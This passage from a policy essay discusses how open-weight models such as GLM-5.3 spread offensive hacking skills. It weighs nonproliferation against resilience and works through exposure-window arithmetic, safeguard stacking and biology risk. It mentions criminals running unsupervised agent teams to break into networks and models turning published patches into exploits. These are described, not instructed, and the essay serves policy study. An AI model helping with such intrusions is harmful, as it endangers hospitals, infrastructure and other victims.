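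In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe was already alarmed by Z.ai's June model. Saxe argues that organised cybercrime involves many separate jobs, such as breaking in, selling access and moving money, and that no single job holds it back, so an AI that helps with all of them could change it a great deal. One criminal could privately run several teams of agents, supervising them as they broke into networks and extended their access. On this view, the best model's skill at finding new flaws matters less than having a fairly good agent that runs without outside oversight.

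Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, argued the opposite on 6 October. GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold that caused the alarm in April, its weights had been public for over a month, and little seemed to have changed. Lambert concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos had leaked. A leak would have led to more incidents, he argued, but by speeding up existing trends rather than creating a new kind of danger. He added that the people who warned of disaster had made a testable prediction, and that it looked likely to fail.

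After Black October, Lambert mostly stood by this but was nervous about it. He wrote that he had no special expertise in security, and that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. He gave more credit to those in the AI safety community who had described a period of instability without predicting a catastrophe. He still thought a single exploit is only one step in an attack, and that people are good at muddling through.

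Lambert also argues that open models provide balance between attackers and defenders. The Firefox experiment and Z.ai's ledger give this some support. In the experiment, Epoch AI, which was not part of Mozilla or among the companies Anthropic had chosen for Glasswing, used a model anyone could download to find a way past Firefox's protections, and helped Mozilla close it. But better tools help defenders only as far as they can act on what the tools find, and repairs are slow. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open models favour attack or defence overall.

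It is also hard to tell whether GLM-5.3's quiet first weeks support Lambert's claim about April. Defenders had almost five months between Anthropic's announcement and the release of GLM-5.3's weights, whereas a leak in April would have given them none. If that time mattered, Glasswing may have prevented the disaster. The small number of fixes in Anthropic's ledger weakens this explanation, because if most of the reported flaws were still open in the autumn, the head start cannot have removed many targets. It would still have given companies time to hire staff, speed up their releases and decide what to fix first.

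Part of the disagreement is about what people mean by disaster. There is no public evidence that attackers have used GLM-5.3 to bring down power grids or hospital systems across a country. But if the number of exploited flaws doubles, many companies can suffer serious harm. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that it is impossible to keep such models away from criminals, and that governments should prepare for a time when everyone has one by improving the security of public and private systems.

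### Hidden attacks and slow effects

The lack of a known catastrophe is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because victims often take months to notice an intrusion. Suppose GLM-5.3 led to serious attacks at a steady rate from 28 August, and each took sixty days on average to be discovered. By 6 October, when Lambert first wrote, about a quarter of the attacks up to then would have been discovered. By early December, about half of the attacks up to then would have been.

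Blanco states that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October. Investigators can rarely trace an attack to a particular open-weight model, so attackers could have used GLM-5.3 in several serious attacks by then without anyone publicly attributing them to it.

Attackers, too, need time to adopt new tools. Even though EternalBlue was ready to use when it was published, the costliest attack that used it came more than ten weeks later. By early December, GLM-5.3 had been available for 14 weeks and Kimi K3.1 Pro for only one month. Criminals still have to rent hardware, build agents around the models and find ways to profit from them. The situation could also improve as maintainers work through their backlogs and companies learn to ship fixes faster.

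### Why biology may be different

The hacking record of 2026 is a poor guide to what would happen if AI gave many people the ability to make dangerous pathogens. Mozilla could close the flaw that Epoch AI reported and send the repair to millions of computers at once, and companies can restore damaged files from backups. But a vaccine takes months to develop and longer to produce and give to billions of people, and a contagious pathogen could kill many of them in the meantime.

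In other respects, biology may be safer, because making a pathogen still takes the laboratory skill that Aum Shinrikyo lacked.

The same open-weight models can also answer questions about biology. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. Counts of software flaws don't measure how much its answers would help a novice in a laboratory.

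## When should controls come, and what can they achieve?

Dangerous hacking skills now take a few months to pass from their first developers to anyone who can rent a large server. Governments can use those months to try to stop the spread or prepare for it. Writers on AI misuse disagree about how to divide effort between the two.

### Three positions on nonproliferation

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction to restrain rival states. They consider terrorists too unpredictable for that, so they also want broad controls on chips, model weights and AI companies' services to stop the spread of dangerous AI capabilities.

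Anyone selling high-end chips would need a licence naming the buyer and any planned transfer, and inspectors would check that the chips were still at the location listed in the licence. New firmware could estimate a chip's location from signal delays and shut the chip down if someone took it to a forbidden country.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that AI companies guard their model weights well enough to keep out well-funded terrorist groups and disloyal employees. They doubt that companies could also keep out the most capable states, because doing so could take years and drive away many of the companies' foreign researchers. They think publishing weights may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, and propose an international ban on publishing the weights of models as skilled as expert virologists.

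For models that people use through a service, companies would add filters, train the models to refuse dangerous requests, and check the identity of researchers who need sensitive knowledge. The law would presume that a developer was partly responsible if someone used its model to cause serious harm. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang prefer this liability rule to licensing because good practice can change every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. They expect every safeguard to miss some attempts, so they combine several. If five safeguards each stopped 60% of attempts independently, about 1% of attempts would get past all five.

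Toner also fears AI-aided terrorism but thinks that trying to prevent the spread of dangerous capabilities indefinitely would fail and damage freedom. Toner would treat the lag before they spread as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do. During that period, governments could help power and water companies rework their security, plan for recovery from large cyberattacks, stockpile protective equipment and expand disease monitoring. Toner offers these measures as a sketch, not as expert recommendations.

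Developers and governments can lengthen a buffer by delaying open releases, or by forecasting a capability earlier so that preparation starts sooner. Toner supports both but warns that even a well-used buffer might be too short. Several new threats could arrive at once, or someone could find a technique that suddenly makes already published models much better at hacking.

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan prioritise resilience over nonproliferation, which they call brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. One breakthrough that made training cheap could defeat it, and the damage would be worse if governments had neglected other defences. Kapoor and Narayanan propose paying experts to find flaws in the systems of schools, hospitals and power grids, as well as technology companies. To guard against biological attacks, they would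 track dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to try to make harmful compounds with AI's help, to find where existing checks fail.

Kapoor and Narayanan think that the more "extraordinary" a government action is, the stronger its justification should be. An action is more extraordinary if it restricts people because of harm that has not yet happened, if the burden falls on companies that did not cause the harm, or if it bypasses the normal lawmaking process. By this test, they regard chip export controls as modest. They also think that testing models before release could give defenders useful time.

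The plan has many safeguards, so "single chokepoint" is not quite a fair description. But most of those safeguards fail together once a developer publishes a model, and the 1% in the example could then rise to nearly 100%. The remaining safeguard is control of the chips needed to run the model, which gets weaker as smaller models catch up.

The three positions overlap more than they seem to. Toner reads Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang as wanting to stop the spread indefinitely, but they call nonproliferation "not a permanent solution" and value the time it gives policymakers to increase resilience. All three positions include screening DNA orders. They differ mainly over how long controls should last and how intrusive they should be. A register of every advanced chip, for example, has no obvious end date, whereas a three-month delay does. They also differ over what officials should do first with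 limited money and attention.

### Why controls on a fixed capability become more intrusive

A control that covers a fixed level of danger becomes harder to enforce as that level becomes easier to reach. In Toner's example of a bomb that needs less uranium every year, inspectors would have more to check each year under the same rule. In 2020, a rule covering models trained with at least as much computing as GPT-3 would have applied to very few developers. According to an estimate cited in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, 29 organisations had trained 56 models above that threshold by 2024.

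Suppose the first developer of a dangerous capability needs 50,000 chips to train it, and the number needed falls fourfold a year. Inspectors would have to look for groups of about 3,100 chips after two years, 200 after four and 12 after six. They would start with a few data centres that satellites can photograph and end up searching university computer rooms and rented offices. If they ignored groups smaller than 3,100 chips, developers could train the capability without inspection from the third year on.

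A frontier target avoids this problem, but it doesn't reach the criminal who is satisfied with a two-year-old model.

Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of nonproliferation to say in advance where they would stop, including whether they would ban open-weight models, require approval for every release, or restrict researchers from moving between countries. If supporters don't answer, Kapoor and Narayanan expect demands for controls to keep growing as models improve. This is a fair challenge to a lasting ban on a fixed capability. It applies less to a delay with a fixed end date, although governments sometimes renew temporary powers.

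### How long are people exposed?

If defences take longer to build than a capability takes to spread, there is a period in which attackers have it and defenders are not ready. Let D be the months that defences need and L the months between a capability's first appearance and its general availability. The exposure E, in months, is:

E = D − L, or zero if L is larger than D

Suppose defences take nine months to build and the lag is five months, which is within AISI's range for hacking. People are then exposed for four months. Delaying the release by three months, or building the defences three months faster, cuts this to one month.

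| Change | Months defences need | Months to prepare | Months exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Release delayed by 3 months | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Defences built 3 months faster | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Forecast 3 months before the capability exists | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Delay and faster defences together | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| One developer delays by 3 months, but a rival publishes after 10 weeks | 9 | 7.3 | 1.7 |

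The last row resembles the events of 2026, when Moonshot published a comparable model about ten weeks after Z.ai. A delay lasts only until one developer publishes a comparable model, while faster defences help regardless of what developers do. But a delay gives all defenders more time, including those nobody has thought to help.

The same model can therefore be safe to publish at one time and dangerous at another. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) defines risk by comparing what a release adds to attackers' abilities with what society can absorb at the time of release. In the example, publication would be acceptable in month nine but not in month five.

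Nine months is also too simple a figure, because defenders work at different speeds. Suppose a hospital is equally likely to need any amount of time from zero to twelve months. With a five-month lag, a hospital is exposed for about two months on average, but the slowest of eleven hospitals needs about eleven months, so it is exposed for about six. If all eleven share a records system that attackers can enter through any one of them, they all stay exposed until the slowest finishes, and helping the fastest finish sooner would not shorten that exposure.

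Many real defenders are slow. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) cites a count by the security firm GreyNoise, which found that a campaign using AI agents against print-management software compromised 395 organisations in 48 countries, half of them schools.

Defenders can also waste a buffer. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) compares restricted access to AI models with a pandemic lockdown. China kept Covid-19 out for about two years, but its vaccines were less effective than the leading Western ones and many old people were unvaccinated. A wave of deaths followed when the restrictions ended. The first months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview had a similar weakness. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* notes that repairs did not speed up along with the discovery of flaws. If finding a flaw takes one month of the nine and repairing it everywhere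 takes eight, instant discovery still leaves an exposure of three months.

### Changing the aggregation rule

The slowest defender determines everyone's exposure only when each defender has to act separately. A government that cannot reduce the number of attackers may still be able to change this by giving the work of defence to a few suppliers, replacing many local defences with a shared one, or helping the weakest defenders.

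Suppliers are easier to supervise than users. If a million people use software from ten companies, a regulator has ten companies to check. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which is due to apply in full from December 2027, takes this approach by requiring manufacturers to provide security updates for products with digital parts. It largely exempts open-source software that people develop without a commercial purpose, and volunteers maintain many programs that hospitals depend on.

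AI developers can also take on some of the duty. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), Moonshot removed hacking data before it released the model's weights. This may have weakened the model, but the model still matched Anthropic's June model in AISI's tests. Skill at hacking overlaps with skill at programming, which customers want, and users can train a published model further on hacking data. A duty on suppliers works better where the supplier must deliver something each time, as a DNA company does.

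A shared defence turns a weakest-link problem into something closer to a best-shot one. When Mozilla ships a fix, Firefox can install it automatically on millions of computers whose owners know nothing about the flaw. Ee and Kraprayoon therefore proposed in 2025 that the best tools go first to a few "keystone" organisations whose software many others depend on. Several of the partners they suggested, including Apple and the Linux Foundation, later joined Project Glasswing.

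But a shared defence can also fail for everyone at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. Software makers test updates to avoid such accidents, but attackers can use the time that testing takes. Ament and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 turned Mozilla's published fixes into attacks before users received them. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) reports an open-source programmer's finding that AI agents could locate a flaw from little more than a rumour of what it was about. Maintainers who keep a flaw secret while they fix it may therefore have to tell fewer people and finish sooner.

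Vaccines that work against many strains, such as the universal flu vaccine that Toner suggests, would be a similar shared defence. One laboratory's success could protect everybody, and manufacturers could start production before anyone knew which strain an attacker would use. People would still have to take the vaccine, but not everyone would need to. If each case would otherwise infect three others and the vaccine fully blocks transmission, immunising two-thirds of the population stops the disease from spreading. The unvaccinated third may still include the people most likely to die, as China's experience shows.

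Governments can also strengthen the weakest defenders through aid and minimum standards. Ee and Kraprayoon cite UPGRADE, a programme of the US health research agency ARPA-H that is spending more than $40 million on tools to find and repair flaws in hospital equipment. One team is building a digital copy of a hospital where engineers can test repairs without endangering patients. The United States has about 6,000 hospitals, so the money comes to less than $7,000 each. It can make a difference only if hospitals share the same tools and have staff who can run them. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest sending engineers to work inside hospitals and water companies that cannot compete to hire them.

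Officials do not always follow their own advice on resilience. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), from Britain's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, addresses its warning to all organisations. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of the US agency that helps protect critical infrastructure. Kapoor and Narayanan attribute this neglect to the number of people who have to cooperate. Resilience needs legislation, money and work by many agencies, while a president can restrict a handful of companies with one order.

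Minimum standards can also become outdated as attackers get faster. A rule that hospitals must install critical repairs within 14 days would have met most needs when attackers took weeks to build an exploit, but it does little against an attacker who needs two days. A stricter rule could force hospitals to install badly tested updates, and fining a poor hospital that cannot comply does not make it safer.

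### Agree early and prepare early

Experience with nuclear weapons, missiles and software suggests that governments should make agreements while few actors hold a capability, and have defences ready before it spreads. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature when about six states had the bomb. Missile controls began after armed groups had the weapons, which have since had to be removed one stockpile at a time. A month before the hacking tool EternalBlue became public, Microsoft patched the flaw it exploited, which protected users who had installed the patch.

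Talks on AI controls have to start earlier than most negotiators are used to. The short American and Chinese statement on nuclear decisions took more than a year to negotiate. If talks take twelve months and the lag is five months, the parties have to start at least seven months before anyone has built the capability. They cannot do that for each new model as it appears, but they could agree in advance on a test and a response. For instance, neither country would allow publication of a model that passes a given test of virology skill until certain defences exist. The ban that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose is close to this. Agreements about frontier training can take longer to negotiate, because the number of builders changes slowly.

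Some defences can also wait longer than others. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes measures that make a shock less likely or less severe, measures that keep essential services running during it, and measures that reduce vulnerability to the next one. A hospital needs backups before an attack, though it can wait until afterwards to learn from it. A vaccine factory takes years to build, so a government that waits for the first case will be too late.

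Even an agreed defence can take years to arrive, as in biology. Toner judged in 2025 that the adaptation buffer for help with known pathogens had already begun, because tests showed that models could soon help novices make them. DNA screening was one of the measures Toner listed, but the new American screening policy does not take full effect until October 2027, more than two years later. If the lag in biology is similar to the lag in hacking, the defence will arrive more than a year after the capability. The need for laboratory skill may limit misuse in the meantime, though nobody planned to rely on it.

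These delays are a reason to work on restrictions and defences together. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that there is only a short time to prepare deliberately while threats from open-weight models are still limited, and that this preparation should reinforce efforts to govern AI, not replace them.

### Are early dangers too uncertain?

Early controls rely on forecasts, and forecasts of disaster have a mixed record. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then published it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to describe bomb-making on the internet. Congress eventually passed a narrower law covering people who knowingly helped a crime. Kapoor and Narayanan use such cases to argue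 that restrictions based on anticipated harm need stronger justification.

Some forecasts of AI test scores have been good, but a test score does not show when a model will be able to carry out a whole attack. In early 2025, researchers predicted that scores on a demanding programming test would rise from about 60% to 87% within a year, according to *The AI Security Landscape* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies. The best models scored around 80% in early 2026, and Mythos later reached 93%.

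How sure a government needs to be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose that society loses 1 unit of benefits for each month of delay and suffers 10 units of harm for each month of exposure if the danger is real. In the earlier example, a three-month delay loses 3 units and could prevent 30, so it is worthwhile if the danger is at least 10% likely. A twelve-month delay loses 12 units but can prevent only 40, because four months are enough to end the exposure, so it is worthwhile only if the danger is at least 30% likely. The same uncertain evidence can therefore justify a short delay but not a long one.

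Uncertainty is a weaker objection to defences. Backups protect a hospital against a fire or an ordinary gang as well as an AI agent, and DNA screening would catch a trained biologist who never used AI. Money spent on a defence would be wasted only if it suited a single threat that never came. An agreement can also make its limits depend on evidence by applying them only after a model passes an agreed test, though somebody then has to run the test before the model is published.

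### Do early controls protect the companies already ahead?

Controls are easiest to agree on early, when few companies have a capability, and those companies help write the rules and stand to gain the most from them. In the exposure example, the first developer has the capability to itself for five months. Delaying everyone else's open release by three months extends that to eight, so customers go 60% longer without a free alternative. The Stimson Center warns that restricting access to models such as Mythos concentrates power in a few companies and government agencies, and draws money and attention away from repairing software. It adds that temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

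Events in June 2026 support part of this concern. On 2 June, Trump ordered a system to screen some frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Ten days later, the White House imposed export controls covering all foreign users of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic withdrew both models because it could not easily comply. Lawfare reports that officials also blocked OpenAI's newest model, then lifted the restrictions on both companies at the end of the month. Because the administration had recently clashed with Anthropic over military use of its models, observers could not be sure that safety was the only motive. Foreign customers also learned that Washington could cut them off, which gives them a reason to choose Chinese models.

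Buffers also divide defenders into those with early access and those without. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, thinks a six-month lag could become a useful window for defence, but notes that someone has to decide who counts as a defender. Most of the first members of Project Glasswing were large American firms. A small hospital in Portugal or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program had no early access to Mythos, although attackers would later have equivalent tools. Ee and Kraprayoon accept that restricted access also delays useful products and makes it hard for outsiders to check a developer's claims.

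In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) reads a joint warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand as an admission that governments can no longer limit AI's offensive hacking skills to well-meaning actors. If they can't, long restrictions on those skills would mostly protect the leading companies' sales. The case for controls is stronger in biology, where defences take longer and one release could do far more damage.

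The design of a control affects how much it favours the leading developers. A limit on publishing models that pass a specific test leaves smaller developers free to train and sell other models, while an expensive licence for all AI development would keep many of them out. Governments can set an expiry date for a delay, so that officials have to justify extending it. They can also have a public body test every developer's model on the same terms, and give hospitals, foreign partners and volunteer maintainers access during the buffer. Wider access makes leaks more likely, so the number of defenders with access has to be limited. But a buffer that only the largest companies can use leaves the slowest defenders as exposed as before.
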